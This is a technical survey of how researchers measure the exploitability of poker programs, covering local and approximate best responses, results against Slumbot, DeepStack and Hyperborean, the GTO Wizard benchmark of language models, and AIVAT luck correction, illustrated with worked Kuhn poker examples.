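Using each program's worst result, Lisý and Bowling conclude with 97.5% confidence that all of them are exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/h. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h. There was no sign of this weakness in the programs' matches against each other, since less than 24 mbb/h separated the two sides in every match among the top three of 2016.

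In the top row, LBR cannot bluff. It can only call or fold when the program bets, so its profits come from how the program bets. Once LBR can bet too, the results also depend on how well the program responds to bets, and most of the programs lose several times as much. Lisý and Bowling do not report LBR's profits from bluffs and from bets on strong hands separately, so the totals do not show whether a program folds too much or calls too much.

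Lisý and Bowling tried to separate errors in handling cards from errors in handling bets. For the two Hyperborean programs, they knew which bet sizes the simplified game contained. When LBR used only those sizes in the last two rounds, the programs never had to translate a bet, yet they still lost 4,743 and 4,789 mbb/h. Allowing 56 bets raised the 2013 version's loss by only about 300 mbb/h and did not raise the 2014 version's. Most of these two programs' losses therefore came from grouping hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the weakness of such programs to translation, which fits another program that Lisý and Bowling tested but not these two.

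### Act1 and Slumbot

Act1 looked the least exploitable of the four. LBR's best version won 3,302 mbb/h from it and 4,020 from Slumbot, although Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the two programs as statistically indistinguishable in head-to-head play, separated by less than 20 mbb/h. Both programs, like Cepheus, played without searching for their opponent's weaknesses.

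But comparing two lower bounds does not establish which program is harder to exploit, because LBR may have missed more of Act1's weaknesses than of Slumbot's. In one setting, with 56 bets available in every round, the order reversed and LBR won three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot. It is safer to conclude that both programs had enormous weaknesses that their close match did not reveal.

### Where LBR fails

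A true best response can never do worse when given more options, because it can ignore the new ones, but LBR can. Against Hyperborean 2013, LBR won 1,048 mbb/h by only folding and calling, but 619 when it could also choose from 56 bets. When it could use those 56 bets only in the last two rounds, it won 5,062. Timbers and colleagues describe this heavy dependence on which actions the evaluator allows as a serious weakness in LBR.

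Lisý and Bowling attribute the pattern to LBR being greedy. It makes large bets too early, before later cards and actions have revealed more about the program's hand. It also makes the program fold while the pot is still small, so it misses the larger mistakes the program would have made in a larger pot. LBR makes the same error in the Kuhn example, where it bets its king and never collects the bet that would have followed a check.

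The effect of timing is clearest against a player who always calls. The best response waits until all the cards are out, then goes all-in whenever its chance of winning is above one half. With stacks of 200 big blinds, it bets half its hands and wins three-quarters of those bets, for an average of 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. When LBR could bet in any round, it won only 34 big blinds per hand, because it went all-in as soon as it was ahead and some of its hands then fell behind. Restricting its bets to the last two rounds raised this to 49, while allowing it only to fold or call reduced it to zero.

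Even with waiting, LBR can fall well short of the exact value. Timbers and colleagues found that it recovers only 64.6% of the exploitability of a player who acts at random (5.69 of 8.80 big blinds, summed over both seats). They describe the game as no-limit hold'em in their text but as limit hold'em in their table. It was probably limit, because their exact value for a player who always calls, 2.33 big blinds, is twice the 1,163 mbb/h that Johanson and colleagues calculated in that game.

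LBR did worst against a program that Lisý and Bowling call Full Cards. The program doesn't group hands, but it uses only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. Its stacks are 100 big blinds, half the usual size. This game is small enough to compute a full best response restricted to the same four actions, which wins 90 mbb/h. LBR, with the same actions in the last two rounds, lost 536 mbb/h. That result is a valid lower bound on exploitability but adds no information, because exploitability is never below zero.

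LBR probably lost because its formula values a check or call as if there will be no more betting. When the program bets again, LBR must either put in more chips or fold and lose the chips it has already put in. In this setting, LBR also had to call every bet in the first two rounds, however weak its hand.

The test became informative again when LBR used bet sizes that were not in Full Cards' strategy. With 56 bets in the last two rounds, LBR won 2,403 mbb/h, exposing a weakness that a test using only Full Cards' own bet sizes would have missed. Full Cards treated each new bet as one of its own sizes, so it misjudged both the pot and the range behind the bet. It still lost 1,981 when it chose at random between nearby sizes. With only the minimum bet, three large multiples of the pot and all-in, LBR won 1,849.

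### DeepStack beats LBR

DeepStack, which beat professional players in 2016, works out a new strategy each time it has to act, rather than preparing a complete one in advance. It starts from the exact cards and bets on the table, so it never has to translate an opponent's bet, and it uses a neural network to estimate what happens beyond a certain point. Moravčík and colleagues ran LBR against it with four sets of options. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/h, with Full Cards for comparison. A minus sign means LBR lost.

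| LBR's options | Against Full Cards | Against DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot or all-in, last two rounds | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bets, last two rounds | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bets, second round only | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

The bottom row is a test of the second betting round, where DeepStack relies most on its neural network. LBR found nothing to exploit even there, and it also kept losing when the researchers changed which bets DeepStack considered. The two rows with 56 bets are the best evidence for DeepStack, because they show that unfamiliar bets do not cause it the problems they cause Full Cards.

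LBR's losses are weak evidence that a strategy is safe. Full Cards has a weakness worth more than 2,400 mbb/h, yet on the top two rows alone it looks at least as safe as DeepStack. Moravčík and colleagues list DeepStack's result as 0 in their summary, noting that LBR could not find a positive lower bound. They add that the tests do not prove DeepStack flawless and suggest only that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

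Moravčík and colleagues prove that the exploitability of DeepStack's method stays below a limit that shrinks as the network's estimates improve and as the program computes for longer. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes when it plans ahead, and the researchers acknowledge that this voids the guarantee.

Bluffs that take more than one bet are an obvious place for weaknesses to hide from LBR. Suppose the pot is 10 and LBR's hand cannot win a showdown. The program folds only 30% of the time to a bet of 10. When it calls, it folds 80% of the time to a second pot-sized bet, now 30, in the next round. A player who planned both bets would win on average

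0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40) = 8.6

Local best response (LBR) looks only one action ahead, so it values the first bet at 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 and never starts the bluff. A version that has to check and call in the early rounds cannot start it there either. A program could therefore beat LBR comfortably while folding far too often to opponents who keep betting.

### LBR in later work

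LBR became a common test for poker programs that search during play, including ReBeL (2020) and Student of Games (2023). It is not used much beyond poker because it relies on checking to the end of the hand. In Liar's Dice, for example, a player must either raise the bid or challenge it, and cannot check. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) complain in *OpenHoldem* that papers on no-limit hold'em use such different measures that their methods are hard to compare. They propose a standard set of four measures, which is sensible because LBR can miss so much by itself.

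*Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians for Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, September 2026) reports LBR results alongside matches against a newer version of Slumbot. The paper's program learns by playing itself and can bet any amount, so its designers do not have to choose a list of bet sizes in advance. After four days of training, it won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h from Slumbot over 900,000 hands, which is compatible with no difference between them. Testing each saved version took about 12 hours of processor time with LBR and 120 against Slumbot.

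The LBR value for the final version is −1,622.7 ± 158.9. Kubíček and colleagues do not say whether the minus sign means a loss for the program or for LBR. They graph the LBR and Slumbot results together under the label "head-to-head performance", which suggests that both figures are the program's results and that it lost to LBR. If so, the program would lose more than twice as much to LBR as it would by folding every hand. This would repeat the 2016 pattern of an even match against another program, here Slumbot, and a huge loss to an opponent that looks for weaknesses. If LBR lost instead, the result puts no useful limit on the program's exploitability.

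In this test, LBR could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in, and it chose its actions only in the last two rounds. With the same options, LBR won 4,020 mbb/h from the 2016 version of Slumbot, so the new program may be much harder to exploit than that version was. But the test hardly measures the program's ability to handle bets of any size, which is the feature Kubíček and colleagues most want to demonstrate. Full Cards beat LBR under the same restrictions but lost heavily once LBR could use other bets.

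An even match with Slumbot is also below the highest standard available. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), a paper from the developers of the commercial program GTO Wizard AI, reports that their program beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100, or 194 mbb/h, over 150,000 hands in 2022.

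## What can an opponent trained against the agent reveal?

LBR misses bluffs that take two bets because its formula assumes that the betting stops after its next action. An evaluator can avoid that assumption by having a learning program play the agent many thousands of times and learn from the results which plans are profitable. The trained opponent is an approximate best response (ABR). Like LBR's, its average winnings are a lower bound on what a true best response would win.

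### Freezing the agent

Programs that learn by playing each other can cycle between strategies, because each faces an opponent that keeps changing. An evaluator removes this problem by freezing the agent's policy while the opponent trains. The agent's bluffs are then random with fixed probabilities, like the shuffle.

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker bets every king and half their jacks, and the second player is a learner holding a queen. When the first player bets, calling loses 2/3 of a chip on average and folding loses 1 chip. These averages stay the same whatever the learner does, so it can try both actions, track the results and settle on calling. This is an ordinary single-player learning problem, and Timbers and colleagues point out that the optimal policy for this problem is exactly a best response.

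An opponent trained against a frozen policy does not have to randomize its actions, because the policy never reacts to it. Kubíček and colleagues note that there is always a best response that doesn't randomize, and that many standard learning methods for single-player problems rely on such an optimal policy existing. Finding a good attack on a bluffer can therefore be much easier than learning to bluff well.

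Some agents are hard to hold fixed while an opponent trains against them, because they change strategy during play. OpenHoldem, the test kit by Li and colleagues, includes a practice program that switches strategy at random after a set number of hands. An ABR that treated each hand separately would learn the best reply to this program's average behaviour. One that remembered earlier hands might work out which strategy was in use and win more.

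### Searching with the agent's own probabilities

In their revised 2022 paper, Timbers and colleagues describe an approximate best response (ABR) called ISMCTS-BR. It adapts the search method of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. ISMCTS-BR chooses each action by simulating the rest of the hand many times.

Each simulation starts by dealing the agent a hidden hand from its exact range, which the ABR computes by Bayes' rule, as LBR does. In the Kuhn example, the first player gets a jack in about a third of the simulations and a king in the rest.

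The simulation then plays forward. On the agent's turns, the ABR draws an action from the agent's real policy. On its own turns, it weighs how well each action has done so far, how often it has tried that action and how highly a neural network rates it. The simulation stops at the end of the hand, or at a situation new to the search, where the network estimates the final result. The ABR keeps one record per information set, whatever the agent's hidden card, so it cannot choose differently against a jack and a king. After the last simulation, it chooses its action according to how often it tried each one.

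The results of the games and searches then train the network. If v is the result it predicted and z the actual one, p(a) the probability it gave to action a and q(a) the share of simulations that tried a, training reduces

(z − v)² − sum over a of q(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term improves the predictions, the second moves the recommendations towards those the search produced, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small.

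Drawing hands from the exact range changes which response the search finds. Suppose the first player bluffs with only a fifth of their jacks. A bet then comes from a jack one time in six, so calling with a queen loses 4/3 of a chip on average and folding is better. A search that dealt jacks and kings equally often would estimate that calling breaks even, and would call every time. Timbers and colleagues note that an earlier version of this search, which does not draw from the exact range, can beat basic agents but does not approach the true best response even with unlimited simulations.

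The trained network replaces LBR's assumption that nobody will bet again. In the earlier example of a two-bet bluff, LBR values the position at −10 once the agent calls the first bet. An ABR that has tried the second bet often enough can learn that the position is worth 8 on average, so it starts the bluff.

This method requires the agent's action probabilities in every situation the search reaches. If the agent is slow, the evaluator can train a fast network to imitate it and search with the imitation. If the agent returns only an action, the evaluator can query it repeatedly to estimate the probabilities, as researchers have to do with most language models. An inaccurate copy makes the ABR weaker, but the result is still a valid lower bound on exploitability as long as the final games are against the real agent.

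The agent's possible hidden hands must also be few enough to list. This is easy in hold'em, which has at most 1,326 private hands, but not in games where a player hides much more information.

### Learning from play alone

Li and colleagues propose an ABR that needs no access to the agent's probabilities. It treats the agent as part of the environment and learns with a standard algorithm, such as PPO or DQN, which estimates the value of each action from experience. After training, the ABR plays a long match against the agent, and the ABR's winnings are the estimate of exploitability. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers recommend AIVAT, which corrects each result for the cards dealt and for the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. These corrections average to zero, so they do not bias the estimate.

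An evaluator can use this method on any program that will play enough hands, including one whose owner keeps its workings secret. However, the ABR must learn the agent's frequencies from results. In Kuhn poker, we can calculate roughly how long this takes. The ABR holds a queen, faces a bet and must learn whether calling is better than folding. Folding always loses one chip, while each call wins or loses two. The table shows how many calls it takes before the average advantage of calling is twice its standard error, for several bluffing frequencies b.

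| Bluffing frequency b | Exploitability, chips per hand | Advantage of calling, chips | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.222 | 1 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 0.056 | 1/3 | 128 |
| 0.4 | 0.022 | 1/7 | 640 |
| 0.35 | 0.006 | 1/27 | about 9,000 |

From the second row to the last, exploitability falls to a tenth of its value while the number of calls grows seventyfold. So small frequency mistakes, the kind that remain in a good bluffing strategy, are the hardest for such a learner to find. An ABR with access to the policy can look up b and calculate the advantage immediately.

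A learner that stopped training too early and kept folding its queens would also give a misleading result, because the bluffer would look impossible to exploit. Against b = 1/2, the learner would win 1/36 of a chip per hand, less than the 1/18 that the second player can win against a flawless opponent.

In no-limit hold'em, learning from play is much harder. Li and colleagues found this when they trained a poker program against its earlier versions. Ordinary PPO had trouble settling on a policy, partly because the luck of the cards made the results erratic. They had to limit the results it learned from to the chips that each player had put in. Freezing the opponent does not remove that luck, so a standard PPO learner might well fail even against a weak agent. The program also became much weaker when they removed the record of earlier bets from its input. An ABR without that record could hardly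 tell which hands the agent was likely to hold.

Li and colleagues report no results from their trained best response. For their own program, they report only a test against LBR, which lost 336 mbb/h over 40,000 hands. They take this as evidence of low exploitability, but LBR also lost to Full Cards until tests with other bet sizes exposed that program's weakness.

### Results where the exact answer is known

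Researchers can test an ABR against policies whose exploitability is already known. In the 2020 version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues report that ABRs with neural networks recovered 94 to 97% of NashConv in Liar's Dice and 86 to 93% in Leduc. The 2022 version adds tests against simple players in three poker games. The table shows the ABR's winnings as a percentage of what a best response would win.

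| Opponent | Leduc | Limit hold'em | No-limit hold'em, four actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always raises | 99% | 89% | 77% |
| Calls or raises with equal probability | 100% | 94% | 95% |
| Always calls | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The researchers did not know the exact values for no-limit hold'em, so they used an upper limit of 50 big blinds per hand for every player except the one that always folds. The true percentages for this game may be higher.

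None of these opponents looks at its cards, so an ABR can do well against them without learning to infer anything about a hand from a bet. Timbers and colleagues therefore also tested unfinished equilibrium strategies, made by stopping CFR+ after ten rounds. They used small versions of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes, and Scotland Yard, a board game about chasing a hidden player. The ABR recovered 94.9% to 99.9% of NashConv. These strategies are a better test, but both games were far smaller than hold'em.

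The two versions of the paper differ sharply on the share of NashConv that each method recovered in one large poker game, which the 2022 version confirms was limit hold'em.

| Method | Against random play | Against a player who always calls |
|---|---|---|
| LBR | 64.6% | 99.1% |
| ABR, 2020 version | 98.9% | 69% |
| ABR, 2022 version | 90% | 97% |

LBR does so well against the player who always calls because its formula assumes that behaviour, which the ABR has to learn. Between 2020 and 2022, the ABR's share rose by 28 percentage points against the caller and fell by 9 against random play, although neither opponent had changed. An evaluator who had only the 2020 result and did not know the exact value would have underestimated the caller's exploitability by almost a third.

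A weak ABR can still be more informative than a match. The 2020 version describes a Leduc agent trained with A2C, a common policy gradient method. The agent lost only 0.72 chips per game to a near-equilibrium opponent, yet its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of random play. The near-equilibrium opponent was not designed to exploit the agent's weaknesses, just as Cepheus was not designed to exploit Hyperborean 2009's. An ABR that recovered 86% of the agent's NashConv, the lowest share reported for Leduc, would have given an estimate of 4.1, which would still have clearly shown that the agent was bad.

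### Slumbot and Go

For strong programs, no exact value is available for comparison. Timbers and colleagues rebuilt the 2016 version of Slumbot with help from its author, then trained an ABR against the reconstruction. The ABR could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in in every round. It won 1,259 mbb/h, so the reconstruction lost much more than a player who folds every hand would.

But LBR had already won 4,020 mbb/h from the original Slumbot with the same four actions, by checking and calling until the last two rounds. The ABR could have played that way too, so if the reconstruction is faithful, a best response with these actions wins at least about 4,000 mbb/h. The ABR won less than a third of that. No one would have expected this shortfall from its scores of 77% and higher against simple players.

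Timbers and colleagues prefer a comparison with the version of LBR that could choose its actions in all four rounds. It won only 522 or 763 mbb/h, depending on its options, and the restriction that made LBR so effective had to come from someone who knew poker. This comparison is reasonable if the aim is a method that works in any game. For judging Slumbot, though, the higher lower bound is the relevant one, regardless of the method used to find it.

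The ABR also had only two bet sizes besides calling, and Full Cards showed how much unfamiliar bets can reveal. Kubíček and colleagues' method might help here. Their program draws its bets from several bell curves and learns where to centre each curve, how wide to make it and how often to use it. It needs several curves because equilibrium play may mix bets of different sizes. An ABR built this way could use just one good size in each situation, and the evaluator would no longer have to choose a list of bets.

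The clearest evidence of how much training matters comes from Go, which has no hidden information or bluffing but can be tested in the same way. Timbers and colleagues trained two AlphaZero-style agents that differed in how they learned to judge positions, and one won only 23% of its games against the other. Yet their ABR won about 20% of its games against this weaker agent and about 40% against the stronger one, so choosing between the agents by their head-to-head results would have favored the one that looked easier to exploit.

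The researchers then trained the ABR against a weaker opponent first. AlphaZero plays better the more simulations it runs per move, so they limited the opponent to one simulation at the start and raised the limit in steps to the full 800. A beginner probably learns little from an opponent it almost never beats. With this curriculum, the ABR won around 90% of its games, so the earlier figures had been far too low. This also casts doubt on the ranking of the two agents, because one may just have been harder for a beginner to learn against.

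### Is the agent sound, or the ABR badly trained?

If an ABR wins little, the agent may be hard to exploit or the training may have failed. Tests on policies of known exploitability help distinguish these cases, and Timbers and colleagues found them particularly useful while developing their method. The test policies should resemble the agent. A player who always folds is easy to beat, so a score of 100% against one doesn't show that the method can detect slightly too many bluffs. In Leduc, an evaluator could take a near-equilibrium strategy, make it bluff a little too often, calculate its exploitability exactly and check whether an ABR trained against it finds the error.

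Percentages become unreliable as a policy approaches equilibrium, because a small error is then a large share of a small total. For such policies, the shortfall is better given in chips or big blinds. In games too large for exact calculation, LBR provides a minimum standard. If an ABR has at least as wide a choice of actions as LBR but wins less, it has not finished learning.

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can end with different strategies, and a small network may be unable to represent a good attack. Evaluators should therefore train several ABRs with different starting weights and network sizes. If all of them fail, the agent is more likely to be sound, but the ABRs may share a weakness, as the first Go runs probably did.

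Every ABR gives a valid lower bound, so the evaluator can use the best one, but must measure its winnings again on fresh hands. Suppose ten ABRs each play 40,000 hands of limit hold'em against an agent that none of them can beat. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, each result has a standard error of 25 mbb/h. On average, the luckiest of the ten will appear to win about 38 mbb/h. The same problem arises if the evaluator saves many versions of one ABR during training and reports the best. Timbers and colleagues instead average the results of the last five versions of the network.

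Plotting the ABR's winnings against the amount of training also helps. If the curve is still rising at the end, more training would probably have raised the bound. The curve can also distinguish agents whose exact exploitability is nearly equal. In Leduc, a player who always folds has an exploitability of 1 chip per hand, and a strategy from seven iterations of CFR+ has 1.01. The ABR took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ strategy because its mistakes are spread over many situations, whereas a bet is enough to beat the player who always folds.

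This difference matters for an agent that will face opponents with limited time and access. Timbers and colleagues suggest that if adversaries can rarely probe an agent, its results in ordinary matches may deserve more weight than its worst-case results.

A reported result should therefore include the training budget. Each experiment by Timbers and colleagues used about 128 specialised chips to play games and four more to train the network. Training took 100,000 steps of 2,048 positions each, or about 205 million positions, an eighth as many steps as AlphaZero's original training. A complete statement would be that an ABR with this budget, four permitted actions and full access to Slumbot's probabilities won 1,259 mbb/h against it. "Slumbot is exploitable for 1,259 mbb/h" omits the details a reader needs to judge whether the true figure is much higher. The 44% of hands that Solly won against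 an opponent trained to beat it should be reported with the same kind of detail.

An ABR can also show what the agent is doing wrong. Timbers and colleagues recommend studying the games the ABR wins to find where the agent is weak. In the Kuhn example, if the ABR learns to call every bet with a queen, that is a sign that the first player bluffs too often.

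## What does a win rate against fixed opponents measure?

Most published scores for poker programs are average winnings against opponents not trained to beat them. In Kuhn poker, we can calculate such scores exactly and compare them with exploitability. The first player again bets every king, never bets a queen and bluffs with a jack with probability b. The three opponents in the second seat differ only in q, the probability that they call a bet with a queen. Otherwise, they all play the same equilibrium strategy. When the first player bets, they call with a king and fold a jack. When the first player checks, they bet every king and a third of their jacks.

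| First player's bluffing frequency b | Exploitability | Score if queens call a third of the time (q = 1/3) | Score if queens always fold (q = 0) | Score if queens always call (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/18 | −1/18 | −1/9 | +1/18 |
| 1/3 | 0 | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| 1 | 2/9 | −1/18 | +1/18 | −5/18 |

One formula gives all nine scores:

u₁(b, q) = −1/18 − ½ · (b − 1/3) · (q − 1/3)

The score differs from the game value by half the product of two errors, one made by the bluffer and one by the caller. The equilibrium caller's error is zero, so all three bluffers score the same against it, and a longer match would not separate them. Against the opponent who always folds queens, the player who bluffs with every jack scores best but is also the most exploitable of the three.

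The same thing happens when players make such errors in both seats. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) calculates how an equilibrium strategy does against two flawed Kuhn players. The "maniac" bets every jack and calls every bet with a queen, while the "nit" bets and calls only with kings. A best response would win a quarter of a chip per hand from either player, but the equilibrium strategy exactly breaks even against both.

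An even stranger strategy also goes undetected against an equilibrium opponent. Suppose the first player bets every jack but checks every king, so every bet is a bluff. An opponent who realised this would call every bet when holding a queen and win 4/9 of a chip per hand. But the equilibrium opponent still folds two-thirds of its queens, and the king earns as much from a check as from a bet, so the first player scores −1/18, the same as a flawless player.

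### Value mistakes and frequency mistakes

An equilibrium opponent does punish some errors. Suppose a first player with the correct bluffing frequency checks a jack, faces a bet and calls. Calling loses two chips instead of one, because a jack can't win a showdown. Against the equilibrium opponent, this lowers the player's score from −1/18 to −1/6.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* distinguishes expected-value mistakes (value mistakes for short) from frequency mistakes. A value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never takes and that loses money even against a perfect opponent, such as calling with the jack. A frequency mistake is the right action taken with the wrong probability, such as bluffing with every jack. Value mistakes are impossible in rock-paper-scissors, because even a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often.

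Caen and colleagues provide a larger demonstration in Leduc, where the twelve biased players described earlier make mostly frequency mistakes. The equilibrium strategy's results against them ranged from −0.047 to +0.041 big blinds per hand. It also scored −0.037 against a copy of itself, so differences of that size are probably luck. It won only 0.018 against the strongly biased maniac, who can lose 1.26.

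Most weak players make both kinds of error, so matches against strong programs are still useful. A program that loses heavily to a near-equilibrium opponent has serious faults. A small loss is much weaker evidence that a program is sound, as the earlier example of the A2C agent in Leduc showed.

### The GTO Wizard benchmark

The best-known current test of this kind uses a commercial opponent, GTO Wizard AI. GTO stands for "game theory optimal", the poker players' term for equilibrium play. In March 2026 its developers opened the program to outside programs through a public interface. They say it learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself and works out its strategy during play. The game is heads-up no-limit hold'em, and both players start every hand with 200 big blinds.

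The developers tested each language model over 5,000 hands. At each decision, the model received the cards it could see, the legal actions and the betting so far. It had to return an action and a sentence or two of reasoning, and could not use calculators or other tools. The developers told it that its opponent was trying to approximate an equilibrium. They also entered four simple programs for comparison. The table gives selected results in bb/100, with standard errors. The first results column corrects for luck by a method explained below.

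| Player | Score corrected for luck | Chips actually won or lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 ± 5.1 | −12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 2.3 | −30.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 6.4 | −53.2 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 ± 7.7 | −85.7 |
| Always folds | −64.6 ± 1.7 | −63.1 |
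| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 13.1 | −173.1 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.0 ± 13.4 | −269.3 |
| Random | −284.9 ± 15.1 | −301.7 |
| Always all-in | −380.6 ± 2.2 | −332.4 |

Given the standard errors, the first four models in the table are too close to rank. Grok 4 did about as well as a program that folds every hand. That program lost less than the usual 75 bb/100, presumably because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folded first. The developers emphasise the improvement within one model family, from GPT-4's −136.2 to GPT-5.3's −16 in less than three years. For comparison, they put the win rate of strong professionals at around 5 bb/100.

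Some of these losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, usually by treating cards of different suits as matching. These errors can lead to value mistakes, which the score counts. The developers also found a pattern that may barely show up in the score. When the opponent opened with a bet, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its best hands and called with almost everything else. Its re-raises included hardly any bluffs, so an observant opponent could safely fold to them, just as the second player in Kuhn poker can fold queens to someone who never bluffs.

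GTO Wizard AI does not look for such patterns or adjust to its opponent. The developers therefore state that the benchmark evaluates only value mistakes, and they leave frequency mistakes to future work. This is exactly true only against a perfect equilibrium opponent. In the formula for Kuhn poker, a bluffer's frequency mistake affects the score whenever the caller's frequencies are also off. The effect can raise or lower the bluffer's score, but it is proportional to the caller's error, so it should be small against a strong program.

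A near-equilibrium player can win far less than the maximum, even against an opponent that makes obvious value mistakes. GTO Wizard AI won 241 bb/100, or about 2.4 big blinds per hand, against the program that always checks or calls. A best response wins 50 big blinds per hand from a player who always calls, more than 20 times as much.

### A proprietary opponent and newer scores

The company behind the benchmark sells poker training tools by subscription (Pitt, 2026, *More Powerful Than Ever*), so it has a commercial interest in its program's reputation. The developers say that GTO Wizard AI has close to zero exploitability, but their main evidence of its strength is a head-to-head win over Slumbot. Slumbot's close match with Act1 shows how little such results can reveal about worst-case losses. Because the program is proprietary, outsiders cannot run an exact or local best response against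 it using its own probabilities. They could still train an opponent against it through the public interface if the company allowed enough hands.

According to GTO Wizard's undated *AI Poker Leaderboard*, no major language model has beaten GTO Wizard AI. The leaderboard lists the version of the program that each entrant faced. This is sensible because the developers plan to keep improving the program, and scores against different versions may not be comparable.

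Two newer models did slightly better or about the same in tests reported in *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026). GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 ± 2.5 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 ± 2.8. The researchers then gave the models a library of advice written by expert players. For each decision, fixed rules classify the hand, the public cards and the betting, select the relevant advice and narrow the list of actions. With this help, GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 ± 2.1 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.7 ± 6.4.

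The researchers also ran the rules without a language model, always taking the first action on the narrowed list. This program lost 13.2 ± 1.9 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5 on its own. Nobody has calculated its exploitability, but a well-informed opponent would have many ways to exploit a program that always takes the first permitted action. If the program bluffs at all, it bluffs with the same hands every time, and the benchmark's scoring can't penalize that.

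Li and colleagues conclude that their assisted models outperform Slumbot, which lost 19.4 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, but acknowledge that the comparison is indirect. Slumbot played its match in 2022, possibly against a weaker version of GTO Wizard AI. Even against the same version, a smaller loss would not show that the models are harder to exploit or would beat Slumbot.

### How AIVAT removes luck

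The benchmark reports a score calculated with AIVAT, the luck correction mentioned earlier, rather than the actual chips won. Judged by chips alone, both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would appear to have beaten GTO Wizard AI, winning 29 and 21 bb/100 respectively.

AIVAT needs a rough estimate of how well each player can expect to do from any point in a hand. Whenever chance or a player with a known strategy selects one of several possible events, the method compares the estimated value after that event with the average over all the events that could have happened. If p(e) is the probability of event e and V(e) the estimated value after it, the luck in that event is

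L(e) = V(e) − sum over e′ of p(e′) · V(e′)

AIVAT subtracts L, an estimate of luck, from the result. L averages zero because events better than average exactly balance those that are worse, so even poor estimates do not bias the score. Better estimates remove more of the luck.

We can follow the calculation through one hand of Kuhn poker. The equilibrium bluffer sits first with a king, and the equilibrium caller has a queen. This deal is worth 4/3 chips to the first player on average, while the average over all six deals is −1/18. The luck of the cards is therefore 4/3 + 1/18 = 25/18. The first player bets. A call would bring two chips and a fold would bring one, and since the queen calls a third of the time, the average is 4/3. If the queen calls, the first player has gained another 2/3 of a chip by luck, so the corrected score is

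2 − 25/18 − 2/3 = −1/18

If the queen folds, the first player has been unlucky by 1/3, and the corrected score is

1 − 25/18 + 1/3 = −1/18

Either way, this single hand gives exactly the player's long-run average. Most hands don't, because the evaluator doesn't know the tested player's probabilities and cannot correct for that player's random choices. In Kuhn poker, some luck remains whenever the first player has a jack and chooses at random whether to bluff.

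Like the LBR tests, AIVAT averages over the known player's whole range. Suppose the first player checks a queen, faces a bet and calls. The first player wins two chips if the opponent has a jack and loses two if the opponent has a king. The equilibrium opponent bets with a third of its jacks and all of its kings, so a king is three times as likely. AIVAT records the average, 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1, whichever card the opponent held.

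For GPT-5.4, averaging over GTO Wizard AI's possible hands reduced the result from +29.05 to +5.52 bb/100. The estimates then credited 9.59 to lucky cards and 13.77 to lucky choices by GTO Wizard AI:

5.52 − 9.59 − 13.77 = −17.84

The developers say AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to a third. The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a match needs about a tenth as many. The saving may have been even greater here. The standard error was 3.7 bb/100 after the correction, so a threefold reduction would imply about 11 before it. The actual result was 47 bb/100 away from the corrected one, a larger gap than a standard error of 11 would make likely.

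AIVAT makes testing language models practical. Playing 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 cost $1,915 and took 636 hours. Without AIVAT, equally precise results would have cost about $19,000.

Caen and colleagues use a simpler method to reduce the effect of luck. They deal the same cards to their program and to an equilibrium strategy, then compare how the two do against the same opponent. Both methods make the score more precise without changing what it measures, so the score from a match against an equilibrium opponent still doesn't reflect frequency mistakes.

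### Cycles and opponent pools

Results against one opponent can be misleading, and results against several may not add up to a consistent ranking. Three Kuhn poker players who take turns in both seats illustrate this. The caller never bluffs and always calls with a queen. The bluffer bets every jack but always folds a queen to a bet. The folder never bluffs and always folds a queen to a bet. The table shows each player's average winnings, in chips per hand.

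| Player | Against the caller | Against the bluffer | Against the folder | Against equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller (b = 0, q = 1) | 0 | +1/12 | −1/12 | 0 |
| Bluffer (b = 1, q = 0) | −1/12 | 0 | +1/12 | 0 |
| Folder (b = 0, q = 0) | +1/12 | −1/12 | 0 | 0 |

The caller beats the bluffer by catching its bluffs, the bluffer beats the folder by stealing pots, and the folder beats the caller because it loses less when the caller holds a king than the caller loses when the folder holds one. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no player is best overall.

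In such a game, the choice of opponents determines which player finishes first. In a tournament with one caller, one bluffer and two folders, the bluffer finishes first. If a second caller replaces one of the folders, the bluffer finishes last with the same strategy. An equilibrium player breaks even in both tournaments but wins neither.

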